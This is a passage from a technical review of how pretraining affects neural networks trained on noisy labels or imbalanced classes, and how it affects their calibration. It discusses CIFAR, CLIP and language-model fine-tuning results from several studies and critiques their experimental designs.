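The advantage of in-domain pretraining grew from 5.4 points on clean labels to 29.9 points at 80% noise. Pretraining used no extra images, so that cannot explain the growth, and neither can a shorter schedule on the noisy labels. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. At 60% noise, SimCLR raised accuracy from 27.4% to 41.8%, and Barlow Twins, another self-supervised method, raised it to 45.3%.

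However, ten epochs is very short for training from scratch. Szczecina and colleagues chose this length because their networks began to overfit clean data at about that point. But their baseline reached only 83.3% on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 96.0% for the larger network that Hendrycks and colleagues trained for 100 epochs. The pretrained network had already trained for 100 epochs on the same images, so part of its advantage may come from that extra training.

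Szczecina and colleagues addressed this by extending supervised training to 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% wrong labels. The network trained from scratch took longer to reach its best accuracy, then quickly became less accurate as it fitted the wrong labels. The network pretrained with only 25 epochs of SimCLR reached a higher peak accuracy and overfitted more slowly. Stopping each network at its peak would therefore not have closed the gap, at least for this dataset and noise rate.

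Pretraining gave no extra protection against wrong labels in a test with moderate noise and early stopping. *SCARF* (Bahri, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) applied in-domain pretraining to 69 tabular datasets. The method replaces 60% of each row's entries with values from elsewhere in the same columns, and the network learns to match the altered row to the original. During supervised training, both the pretrained networks and those trained from scratch stopped when their error on a correctly labelled validation set no longer improved. Pretraining raised accuracy by an average of 2.4% in relative terms with clean training labels, and by 2.3% when 30% of the labels had been replaced with random draws. These averages leave out datasets on which the two kinds of network performed about equally.

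The CIFAR-10 results are similar at low noise. With 20% wrong labels, the gain from SimCLR was 6.0 points, barely more than the 5.4 points without noise. Pretraining seems to give extra protection mainly when a large share of the labels is wrong or when training runs too long. People with noisy data often lack the clean validation set they could use to decide when to stop.

### Labels with natural errors

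People do not make mistakes evenly across classes, so results from artificial label noise may be misleading. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N contain the CIFAR images with labels from human annotators, including their mistakes. Szczecina and colleagues compared training from scratch with in-domain SimCLR pretraining on three sets of these labels.

| Labels | Share wrong | From scratch | In-domain SimCLR |
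|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, first set | about 10% | 81.1% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, second set | about 40% | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | about 40% | 43.9% | 47.6% |

At 40% noise, the gains were 6.0 and 3.7 points, compared with 9.8 and 9.0 points for artificial errors at the same rate. Pretraining lasted 50 epochs here instead of 100, but in an earlier test the benefit had already begun to level off by 50 epochs. The gains are more likely smaller because people tend to confuse classes that look alike. Self-supervised features place similar images close together, which helps to expose a cat labelled "ship" but helps less with a cat labelled "dog".

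In-domain pretraining also helped on Clothing-1M, a set of about a million images. Its labels were collected automatically from the internet, and roughly 40% of them are wrong. A ResNet-50 pretrained in-domain with SimCLR was more accurate than one trained from scratch, and after 20 epochs of pretraining it also overtook one that started from ImageNet weights.

Szczecina and colleagues trained a vision Transformer on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, with artificial label noise. With 40% wrong labels, training from scratch reached 83.2%, while seven in-domain methods reached between 92.2% and 96.2%. Fine-tuning from the published weights of DINOv2, a general-purpose model that others had pretrained on outside images, reached 92.9%. These figures need some caution because the preprint describes this supervised training as being "on the test set", presumably a slip for the training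 set.

In-domain pretraining worked less well with few images. On PASCAL VOC, a pixel-labeling task with only about 1,500 training images, ImageNet weights were much better than in-domain pretraining alone. Running SimCLR on the VOC images, starting from ImageNet weights, gave the best results, and its lead over ImageNet weights alone grew when at least half the labels were wrong.

### Why ImageNet weights helped so little at 80% noise

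Szczecina and colleagues conclude that ImageNet weights offer little or no advantage over training from scratch when label noise is high. Their results support this only at 80% noise, since at 60% the weights still raised accuracy by 14.5 points. The average gain at 80% was 6.4 points, but this figure is uncertain. Accuracy with ImageNet weights had a standard deviation of 7.2 points across the five seeds, so the gain is only about twice its standard error.

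Converting the noise rates to values of s, and assuming that every network performs at chance when s = 1, puts these results roughly on the 2019 scale. The area is then about 38 for training from scratch, 30 for ImageNet weights and 25 for in-domain SimCLR. ImageNet weights therefore reduced the area by 22%, about half the reduction that Hendrycks and colleagues reported.

Szczecina and colleagues attribute the weakness of ImageNet weights to the difference between ImageNet's images and CIFAR's. Before any supervised training, the CIFAR-10 classes formed visible clusters in the SimCLR features but not in the ImageNet features. But a difference in subject matter is not a convincing explanation, because ImageNet contains many of the same animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10, and the 2019 gains remained after the related classes were removed.

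Image resolution could be part of the explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet images at 32 × 32 pixels, the same size as CIFAR's, while standard ImageNet weights come from training on images of about 224 × 224. The network's first layer could also matter. A standard ResNet-18 starts with 7 × 7 filters and halves the image's width and height twice, which would shrink a CIFAR image to 8 × 8 before the main layers. Szczecina and colleagues used 3 × 3 filters instead and removed the early shrinking. Standard first-layer weights do not fit this design, and they do not explain in the preprint how they adapted them. If the first layer started from random weights, the later layers would have received inputs quite unlike those they were trained on. In their 2019 study, Hendrycks and colleagues used the same network design for pretraining and fine-tuning, so this problem did not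 arise.

Neither difference is likely to fully explain the result. The same ImageNet weights in the same altered network worked better than SimCLR on clean labels and with 20% noise, so they transferred something useful. On Clothing-1M, where the images were 224 × 224, in-domain pretraining still beat ImageNet weights.

The optimiser also differed. Szczecina and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.001. Hendrycks and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum, which usually changes the weights much less than Adam at the same learning rate. Larger changes could let noisy labels overwrite the ImageNet features, although the SimCLR features withstood training with Adam. A direct test would be to pretrain the altered ResNet-18 on ImageNet at 32 × 32 and repeat the runs with 80% noise. Neither study did this, so the cause of the difference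 is unknown.

### Fine-tuning language models and CLIP on wrong labels

Large pretrained models can also lose a lot of accuracy when fine-tuned on wrong labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers the language models GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). In one experiment, the models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative from data in which some labels were wrong.

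| Model | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With two classes, guessing is right half the time, so 57.7% is a poor result. Qwen2 had reached 70.0% before any fine-tuning, so training on the noisiest labels lowered its accuracy. Spelling errors in the reviews changed accuracy by less than half a point in almost every case. Llama-2 did better with 30% wrong labels than with none, which suggests that single runs vary considerably. The experiment did not include models trained from scratch, so it cannot show how much worse they would have done.

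The evidence is mixed on whether lightweight fine-tuning helps with wrong labels. It might, because a method that changes few weights has less capacity to memorise them. LoRA, a common lightweight method, freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices alongside them. With 40% wrong labels, GPT-2 reached 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. But *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also cites a 2024 study by Kim, Kim and Lee, who found lightweight methods generally more robust at noise rates from 20% to 60%. The DINOv2 results on EuroSAT fit both findings to some extent. As noise rose from 0% to 40%, a linear probe lost 1.9 points and full fine-tuning lost 3.8, but full fine-tuning finished slightly ahead, at 92.9% compared with 92.6%.

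Training on wrong labels can make a pretrained model less accurate even when its weights are frozen. In *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied prompt tuning of the image-text model CLIP. Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and learns 16 vectors that replace the ordinary words before each class name. On a dataset of car models, CLIP was 65.3% accurate without tuning. Tuning raised this to 71.6% with 40% wrong labels but lowered it to 61.8% with 60% wrong and 40.5% with 80% wrong. On EuroSAT, where untuned CLIP was only 42.9% accurate, tuning raised accuracy to 76.0% even with 80% wrong labels. Tuning on noisy labels is therefore more likely to be worthwhile when the pretrained model starts out poor at the task.

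Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the size of the corrections that wrong labels cause. With the standard loss, the correction to each class score depends on the difference between the model's probability for that class and the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose CLIP gives a picture of a car a probability of 0.98 for "car" and 0.01 for "dog". If the label is "car", the differences across all classes add up to only 0.04. If the label is wrongly "dog", they add up to 1.98, close to the maximum of 2. So the more confidently a pretrained model recognises an image, the larger the correction a wrong label makes to what the model has learned. Li and colleagues measured corrections near this maximum for mislabelled images at the start of tuning CLIP.

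### Wrong labels in the pretraining data

The large collections of labelled and captioned images used for pretraining also inevitably contain errors. To test their effect, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, pretrained ResNet-50s on ImageNet after changing 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels to random wrong classes. They also trained CLIP-style models on YFCC15M (about 15 million image-text pairs) after swapping the same shares of captions between images. They then froze the features and trained linear probes on other tasks.

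On 14 classification datasets whose test images resembled the training images, average accuracy rose when 5% or 10% of the pretraining labels were wrong, then fell as the noise increased further. For probes trained on one kind of image, such as photographs, and tested on others, such as sketches and clip art, even 5% noise lowered accuracy, and more noise lowered it further. Testing only on familiar kinds of images could therefore make slightly noisy pretraining data look beneficial when it has already made the features less reliable on other kinds.

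To look for an explanation, Chen and colleagues measured how much the features varied along each of their main directions. Noise in the pretraining labels spread the variation over more directions. They suggest that a slight spread gives a probe more detail for separating familiar classes, but that at higher noise rates the extra directions mostly reflect memorised errors. The share of variation along the strongest direction also shrank as noise increased, which correlated with worse results on unfamiliar kinds of images. These correlations do not prove that the change in the features caused the change in accuracy.

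The researchers then trained a small add-on that reshapes the frozen features. With it, a model pretrained on clean labels performed about as well on familiar kinds of images as one pretrained with 5% noise. The early benefit of noise seems to come from how it changes the shape of the features, which can be done without wrong labels. The main comparisons all use frozen features, and full fine-tuning could repair some of the damage or add to it. Self-supervised pretraining on images alone avoids wrong labels at this stage.

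## Learning from classes of very different sizes

Even when every training label is correct, a network can do badly on classes with few examples. This can happen because a class is rare relative to the others, so the network learns to favour the common ones, or because the class has too few images for the network to learn what it looks like. The 2019 experiment on class imbalance mixes these two problems, so its large gains from pretraining are hard to interpret.

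### How a network fails on rare classes

In *Identifying and Compensating for Feature Deviation in Imbalanced Deep Learning*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet from scratch on a reduced version of CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images in the largest class and 50 in the smallest. The network classified nearly 100% of the training images correctly in every class, but its test accuracy dropped sharply for the small classes, which means it had overfitted them. This differs from the usual explanation that networks neglect rare classes because common classes dominate the loss.

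Part of the problem was in the final layer, where each class has its own set of weights. The weights for common classes were larger overall, which biased the network towards those classes. But this bias cannot explain why the network correctly classified training images from rare classes but misclassified test images from those classes.

For each class, Ye and colleagues measured the distance between the average features of the training images and those of the test images. They drew the same number of training images from every class, so that small samples alone could not explain the result. The distance was larger for smaller classes. The final layer had learned to recognize rare classes from the features of their training images, but their test images had different features.

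A simple classifier using features fixed in advance showed no such shift. It also did badly on rare classes, but it already misclassified them in training, and giving rare classes more weight can help correct that. This difference matters for pretrained networks because fine-tuning can leave the features almost unchanged or change them completely.

### Oversampling, SMOTE and cost-sensitive weighting

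Oversampling repeats the images of rare classes until all classes are the same size. It needs no new data, but the network trains on the same few rare-class images many times.

SMOTE adds new examples to a rare class instead of copying existing ones. It takes two similar examples from the class, x and x′, and adds the point x + λ(x′ − x), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. For images, the new point is a blend of the two pictures.

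Cost-sensitive weighting leaves the data unchanged and weights each image's loss in inverse proportion to the size of its class, so an image from a class of 250 counts 20 times as much as one from a class of 5,000. If the network already classifies the training images from small classes correctly and with high confidence, their losses are close to zero, and multiplying them by 20 changes little.

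### The 2019 experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues removed images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 so that the class sizes followed a power law. The number of training images in class c was

n(c) = a / (b + (c − 1)^γ), rounded to a whole number.

They called γ the imbalance ratio and tested seven values from 0.2 to 2.0. For each, they chose a and b so that the largest and smallest classes had 5,000 and 250 images on CIFAR-10, and 500 and 25 on CIFAR-100. The published formula has −γ as the exponent, presumably a misprint. The minus sign would make classes larger as c increases, but the paper describes the later classes as the rare ones. It would also require dividing by zero to calculate the size of the first class.

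The three rebalancing methods used the same training schedule as the network trained from scratch. The table gives the average test error over all classes, followed by the error on minority classes, meaning those smaller than the average class.

| Training | CIFAR-10, γ = 0.2 | CIFAR-10, γ = 2.0 | CIFAR-100, γ = 0.2 | CIFAR-100, γ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 23.7% / 26.0% | 15.8% / 20.2% | 69.7% / 72.0% | 47.0% / 57.1% |
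| Cost-sensitive | 22.6% / 24.9% | 16.0% / 20.1% | 67.6% / 70.6% | 46.5% / 56.7% |
| Oversampling | 21.0% / 23.1% | 15.3% / 19.8% | 62.4% / 66.2% | 46.6% / 56.9% |
| SMOTE | 19.7% / 21.7% | 15.7% / 20.4% | 57.4% / 61.0% | 45.8% / 56.3% |
| Pretrained | 8.0% / 8.8% | 7.2% / 9.4% | 37.8% / 41.8% | 33.5% / 42.2% |

Pretraining beat every rebalancing method by a wide margin in all four columns. Cost-sensitive weighting barely helped, as one would expect if the network had already fitted the rare training images. Pretraining's gains depended little on ImageNet classes that resemble CIFAR-10's. Removing the 153 related classes raised total error by 2.1 points, while pretraining beat SMOTE by at least 8.5 points at every value of γ.

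### Imbalance or too little data

The name "imbalance ratio" is misleading, because the largest class is 20 times the size of the smallest at every value of γ. What changes is the size of the classes in between, and with it the total amount of data. Solving for a and b gives, for CIFAR-10,

n(c) = 5,000 / (1 + 19 × ((c − 1)/9)^γ).

At γ = 2.0, the ten CIFAR-10 classes have 5,000, 4,050, 2,580, 1,607, 1,052, 728, 529, 400, 312 and 250 images, or about 16,500 in total. At γ = 0.2, the first class still has 5,000, but the second has only 378 and the rest decline slowly to 250, for a total of about 7,600. By the same calculation, CIFAR-100 has about 15,500 images at γ = 2.0 and 3,500 at γ = 0.2. The original datasets have 50,000 images each, so even the mildest setting removes about two-thirds of the data, and the most severe removes 85% of CIFAR-10 and 93% of CIFAR-100.

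The imbalance experiment tests training on small datasets as well as on unequal classes. In the 2018 study, detectors trained from scratch already did worse than pretrained ones with about 25,000 labelled objects, over three times as many as the 7,600 labelled pictures in this experiment. In their conference slides, Hendrycks and colleagues quoted that study's condition of "enough target data", which the imbalance experiment probably does not meet.

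The errors also look like an effect of scarce data. From γ = 2.0 to γ = 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training set shrank by more than half, and error rose by 7.9 points for the network trained from scratch but only 0.8 points for the pretrained network. A network that already has useful features would show the same advantage on small balanced datasets.

On CIFAR-10 at γ = 2.0, pretraining cut the error on the seven rare classes, those smaller than average, by 53%. It cut the error on the other three by roughly 60%, from about 5.5% to 2.1%; these figures follow from the two published averages. If pretraining specifically protected rare classes, it should have reduced their errors by the larger proportion. Hendrycks and colleagues note that much of the total gain comes from the rare classes, which is true in percentage points, but those classes also had the most errors to remove.

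The shorter training from scratch may have widened the gap. In 100 epochs on 7,600 images, the network processes about 760,000 images, counting repeats, compared with 5 million on the full dataset. Longer training might have helped, but it could also have increased overfitting.

A balanced training set of the same total size, with about 760 images in each CIFAR-10 class, would separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having little data. If pretraining lowered the error as much on that set, the gain would not depend on imbalance. The 2019 study did not include this comparison. Its results are good evidence that pretraining helps with small, imbalanced datasets, which are common in practice, but weak evidence that it counteracts the imbalance itself.

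### Full fine-tuning and very rare classes

Researchers now often start from large general-purpose models such as CLIP and fine-tune them on imbalanced data. Shi, Wei and Li (2025), in *LIFT+*, found that the fine-tuning method can determine whether performance on very rare classes improves or worsens. They used two imbalanced datasets. ImageNet-LT has 115,800 images in 1,000 classes, with 5 to 1,280 images per class. Places-LT has 62,500 scene images in 365 classes, with 5 to 4,980 per class. Head classes have more than 100 training images and tail classes fewer than 20. The test sets are balanced.

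They compared CLIP with no tuning, with a new final layer on frozen features, with full fine-tuning, and with two lightweight methods. One trains a small, arbitrary selection of the existing weights. The other, AdaptFormer, adds small trainable modules and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| CLIP | ImageNet-LT, all | Head | Tail | Places-LT, all | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
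| Untuned | 67.9% | 69.0% | 67.2% | 39.9% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| Final layer only | 74.6% | 77.9% | 67.7% | 49.6% | 49.3% | 47.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 73.2% | 81.3% | 51.9% | 47.5% | 51.9% | 35.0% |
| Arbitrary few weights | 77.7% | 80.9% | 72.5% | 51.8% | 51.7% | 50.8% |
| AdaptFormer | 78.3% | 81.0% | 73.4% | 52.1% | 51.5% | 51.7% |

Full fine-tuning left tail classes 15.3 points less accurate than untuned CLIP on ImageNet-LT, and 10.9 points less accurate on Places-LT. Lightweight fine-tuning raised tail-class accuracy by about 5 to 6 points on both, and it was almost as good as full fine-tuning on head classes. Shi and colleagues tried six learning rates for full fine-tuning, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the difference. The design of AdaptFormer, a lightweight method, is not the main reason either, since training an arbitrary subset of the weights worked nearly as well. The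 best results came from training about 0.1% to 2% of the weights, and accuracy tended to fall as the share grew.

To find the cause, Shi and colleagues compared the average features of different classes, to see how well the network separates them, and compared each image's features with its class's average. Training only a new final layer left the features of different classes fairly similar, which limited accuracy on head classes. Full fine-tuning separated the classes almost completely, but in tail classes the features of test images were no longer distributed around the class average as those of training images were. Lightweight fine-tuning separated the classes about as well without causing this mismatch. The mismatch closely resembles the one that Ye and colleagues found in networks trained from scratch, so full fine-tuning seems to bring back a problem that pretraining could have avoided.

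All the tuned models in the table used logit adjustment, a correction for unequal class sizes, so a lack of rebalancing does not explain the loss either. During training, logit adjustment adds the logarithm of each class's share of the data to that class's score. On ImageNet-LT, this lowers the rarest class's score by ln(1,280/5), or about 5.5, relative to the most common class's, and the network must learn to give the rare class higher scores to compensate. The network still gives these higher scores at test time, when the adjustment is removed.

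The correction depends on an assumption about the features. For a class y and features φ,

P_train(y | φ) ∝ P_test(y | φ) × [P_train(φ | y) / P_test(φ | y)] × [P_train(y) / P_test(y)].

Logit adjustment removes the last bracket, which is the difference in class sizes. The middle bracket compares the features of class y in training with those in testing, and logit adjustment treats it as 1. When full fine-tuning shifts the features of tail classes, that bracket is no longer 1 and the correction is wrong. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate the bracket reliably from a handful of images, so it is better to avoid the shift.

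In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues tuned every weight and still made their model much more accurate on rare classes, but their rare classes were larger. Their smallest CIFAR-100 classes had 25 images, which counts as medium-sized here. On ImageNet-LT, full fine-tuning raised accuracy on medium-sized classes from 67.3% to 72.8% and harmed only classes with fewer than 20 images. AdaptFormer was more accurate on medium-sized classes too, at 77.5%.

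A class that is rare in the fine-tuning data may also have been common in CLIP's pretraining data. Untuned CLIP recognised the tail classes of ImageNet-LT nearly as well as the head classes, so it had clearly learned about many of them already. But on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of 437,500 pictures of 8,142 species, even a larger version of CLIP identified only 5.8% of the pictures without tuning. Compared with a network that Shi and colleagues list as trained from scratch, their main model, which has the same architecture but starts from CLIP, raised tail accuracy from 41.0% to 71.7% on ImageNet-LT, but only from 74.8% to 80.8% on iNaturalist. Prior knowledge of the classes could explain the difference, but iNaturalist also has nearly four times as many training images, so scarcity could again be part of the reason.

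### Imbalance inherited from pretraining

Pretraining data are imbalanced too. For example, the internet has far more captioned pictures of dogs than of most beetle species. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) distinguish "data imbalance", which comes from unequal class sizes in the fine-tuning data, from "parameter imbalance", which comes from unequal class sizes in the pretraining data and persists in the pretrained weights.

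Outsiders usually cannot count the examples of each class in a model's pretraining data, so Chen and colleagues estimated the class shares from the model's behaviour. On a balanced set of labelled images, they searched for the shares whose logarithms, when subtracted from CLIP's scores, gave the lowest loss. They then sorted the classes of Places-LT into three groups by number of fine-tuning images and three by estimated pretraining share, giving nine combinations. After lightweight fine-tuning, accuracy was lowest for classes that were rare in both datasets. Logit adjustment largely removed the differences due to the fine-tuning data, but not those due to the estimated pretraining shares. It even reduced accuracy for classes with many fine-tuning images but a small pretraining share.

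Chen and colleagues found that including the estimated pretraining shares in the adjustment during training made almost no difference to accuracy. With the shares included, accuracy was 77.10% on ImageNet-LT and 51.48% on Places-LT. When they corrected the tuned model only for the fine-tuning data, it was 77.12% and 51.56%.

They also tested whether logit adjustment improves the features or only the final layer. To bypass the final layer, they classified each test image by the labels of the images with the most similar features. On ImageNet-LT, accuracy was 71.25% after training with the standard loss and 71.36% with logit adjustment, and the tail classes gained only 0.3 points. Rebalancing therefore works mainly through the final layer. That is enough for data imbalance, because lightweight fine-tuning lets the new data change only a small part of the network. It is not enough for parameter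 imbalance, which is in the frozen weights, because adjusting the scores cannot supply features that the model never learned.

This argument is weakest in its estimate of the pretraining shares, which comes from CLIP's predictions rather than a count of its training data. CLIP may rarely predict a class because pretraining included few pictures of it, but also because the class looks like several others or has an ambiguous name. Classes that look alike or have ambiguous names would stay difficult after rebalancing whatever their share of the pretraining data, so the persistent gap may partly reflect how hard the classes are.

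A comparison of CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP gives some independent support for the idea that the difficulty of a class depends partly on the pretraining data. The three models share an architecture but learned from different collections of images and captions. Without fine-tuning, CLIP was 45.5% accurate on the tail classes of Places-LT and 36.6% on the head classes, while OpenCLIP scored 40.3% and 41.4%. Accuracy on the same class differed by 10 to 12 points on average between any two of the models. Lightweight fine-tuning reduced this difference to between 3 and 4 points. Two runs of the same model would also differ somewhat, so the part of the remaining difference that comes from pretraining is probably smaller than that.

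Chen and colleagues then combined the predictions of all three models, reasoning that each had missed different features. Tail accuracy on ImageNet-LT reached 75.0%, compared with 72.6% for the best single model. But accuracy on the head classes also rose, from 80.5% to 82.2%, and combining several models usually improves accuracy. Comparing this result with a combination of three separately pretrained copies of CLIP would show how much of the gain comes from the variety of pretraining data.

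### Self-supervised pretraining on unequal classes

Self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, may pass on less imbalance than supervised pretraining. Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021) pretrained networks on balanced and imbalanced images, with and without labels, and compared how much the imbalance harmed the resulting features. The harm was significantly smaller without labels. This held across different dataset sizes, which makes a shortage of data a less likely explanation than in the 2019 experiment. The advantage was greatest when the networks were then applied to data from a different source.

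Liu and colleagues suggest that self-supervised networks learn richer features from the common classes. A supervised network that sees thousands of dogs and cats but only a few dozen deer can get most of its answers right without learning much about antlers or hooves. A self-supervised network also has to distinguish one dog picture from another, so it may learn features of legs, fur and backgrounds that later help it recognise deer.

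Yang and Xu also reported in 2020 that self-supervised pretraining is insensitive to imbalance in its training data. *On Representation Learning Under Class Imbalance* reached the same conclusion after experiments in several domains, and found rebalancing the training data ineffective. It recommends learning features through self-supervised pretraining before fine-tuning on the imbalanced labels.

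These findings do not necessarily conflict with the inherited imbalance in CLIP. CLIP learns from captions, which name some things far more often than others, so its training signal has some of the same imbalance as a set of labels. Self-supervised pretraining on images alone uses no captions, although rare subjects still appear in fewer images. Running the nine-group test on a model pretrained only on images, with a known number of images per class, would show how much of the imbalance comes from the captions.

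## Whether confidence matches accuracy

Hendrycks and colleagues use calibration to support their claim that pretraining reduces overfitting. The strength of that claim depends partly on how one measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers sort a network's test predictions by confidence and divide them into groups, or bins. In each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. If bin b holds n_b of the n predictions, then

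mean absolute error = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

RMS error = √[ Σ (n_b/n) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² ],

where RMS stands for root mean square. Most papers call the mean absolute error the expected calibration error, or ECE.

For example, suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It is 90% confident in 50 of them and gets 80% of those right. It is 60% confident in the other 50 and gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and 0 points, so the mean absolute error is 5 points. The RMS error is √(0.5 × 10² + 0.5 × 0²), or about 7.1 points. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is more useful when a few badly overconfident predictions could do most of the harm.

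The choice of bins also affects the result. Bins of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, can leave some bins nearly empty, because a good classifier is close to 100% confident most of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues instead used adaptive bins of 100 predictions each. If each of 100 predictions has an 80% probability of being right, the share that is right will typically differ from 80% by about 4 percentage points by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated network would have a measured calibration error above zero. Larger bins reduce this error but can hide real miscalibration, since overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Calibration errors from studies with different bins are not directly comparable.

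Low calibration error alone does not make confidence useful. A classifier that is right on 80% of images and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify its mistakes.

### How long training produces overconfidence

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. This loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training image correctly, because a right answer with 99% confidence has a lower loss than one with 90%.

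Enlarging all the scores is an easy way to lower the loss. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox give "cat" a probability of 67%. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises it to 87%. The answer is still "cat", but if the picture shows a cat, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14.

The network still makes mistakes on test images, and larger scores make it more confident in those too. If the picture shows a dog, doubling the scores lowers the probability of the right answer from 24% to 12% and raises the loss from 1.41 to 2.14. The loss on new images can therefore rise while accuracy stays the same. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found this pattern in practice. As training continued, their network began to overfit in terms of the loss and concentrated its probability on fewer classes, which they think explains its overconfidence. They also propose temperature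 scaling, which reverses this inflation by dividing all scores by one number fitted on held-out data, without changing any answer.

If this account is right, pretraining could improve calibration in two ways. Better features lead to fewer mistakes on new images, so high confidence is more often justified. A pretrained network also needs fewer epochs on the task, so its scores have less time to grow. In the second case, the gain would come from the shorter training, and what the network learned in pretraining would matter only because it makes shorter training possible.

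### The 2019 calibration results

Hendrycks and colleagues trained the pretrained networks on the task for much less time than the networks without pretraining, as in their other experiments. The table gives calibration errors in percentage points.

| Dataset | Mean absolute, from scratch | Mean absolute, pretrained | RMS, from scratch | RMS, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
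| CIFAR-100 | 10.3 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

Pretraining at least halved both calibration errors on every dataset. With bins of 100 predictions, chance could account for much of the remaining error on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, so the true improvement there may be somewhat larger than measured.

Better accuracy could explain the CIFAR-10 result, since a network's average overconfidence can't exceed its error rate. The mean absolute calibration error fell by a factor of 2.4, and in Kumar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, pretraining cut the error rate by a factor of three.

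Higher accuracy is a much less plausible explanation for the improvement on CIFAR-100, where the mean absolute calibration error fell by a factor of 4.1. If calibration error had fallen only in proportion to misclassification, pretraining would have had to cut the error rate from roughly 19%, the figure for a larger network trained from scratch, to about 5%. Nothing else in the 2019 study suggests that the pretrained network was nearly that accurate.

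The choice of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. The RMS error on CIFAR-10 was 3.1 after pretraining on the scene photographs of Places365, compared with 2.9 after ImageNet. Switching to Places365 lost only about 6% of the gain from pretraining, compared with about a quarter in the label-noise experiment. Calibration therefore seems to depend less than robustness to label noise on what the pretraining images show. One possible explanation is that most of the improvement came from the short schedule, which was the same for both pretraining sets. Another is that calibration depends only on very general features, such as edges and textures, that a model can learn from any large set of photographs.

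Training a network from scratch and stopping when its loss on held-out images is lowest would help to separate these explanations. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the pretrained networks with baselines trained for the full 100 epochs, so overconfidence had ten times as long to develop on CIFAR. Dropout, which only the baselines used, probably reduced it somewhat. The results are good evidence that the usual way of fine-tuning a pretrained network gives better calibration than the usual way of training from scratch, but weaker evidence that the starting weights are the reason.

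### When newer image models became underconfident

Guo and colleagues' networks were overconfident, and for several years researchers treated overconfidence as the usual fault of neural networks. But Minderer and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the best models of the time, including vision Transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than earlier ones.

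That trend did not last. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, Swin Transformer and Vision Transformer, or ViT). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were more accurate but had a larger expected calibration error (ECE). ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4 points, while ViT was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 3.8. The newer models were mostly underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

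Higher accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be, but it does not guarantee better calibration because the model can still be very underconfident. Hekler and colleagues suggest that cautious predictions may be preferable in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous.

Heavy pretraining may not explain the underconfidence. All three newer models had learned from ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet, before training on the standard 1,000 classes, and BEiT and EVA had also learned to reconstruct hidden parts of its images. But the ViT had also learned from a large version of ImageNet, and it was much better calibrated than ConvNeXt. Those two networks also differ in architecture and training methods. Only the ResNet-50 and the Swin Transformer trained on the standard set alone.

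Regularisation, which limits overfitting, is another possible cause. Label smoothing, a common regularisation technique, directly teaches a network to be less confident by lowering the target for the labelled class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and spreading the rest over the other classes. Minderer and colleagues recommend temperature scaling after training instead of label smoothing if calibration is the goal. Hekler and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data and regularisation, and that doing so would require many large training runs that change one factor at a time.

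### Calibration on altered and unusual photographs

The newer models had a clearer advantage when the test images changed. Hekler and colleagues applied 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as fog and blur, each at five levels of severity. As the damage worsened, all the models became less accurate. Calibration error rose in the older models but fell in the newer ones.

They found a similar difference on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected in the same way as the originals. ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on the original test images for the newer models and 1.6 to 5.1 points higher for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, the older models became much worse calibrated, while the newer models' calibration changed little.

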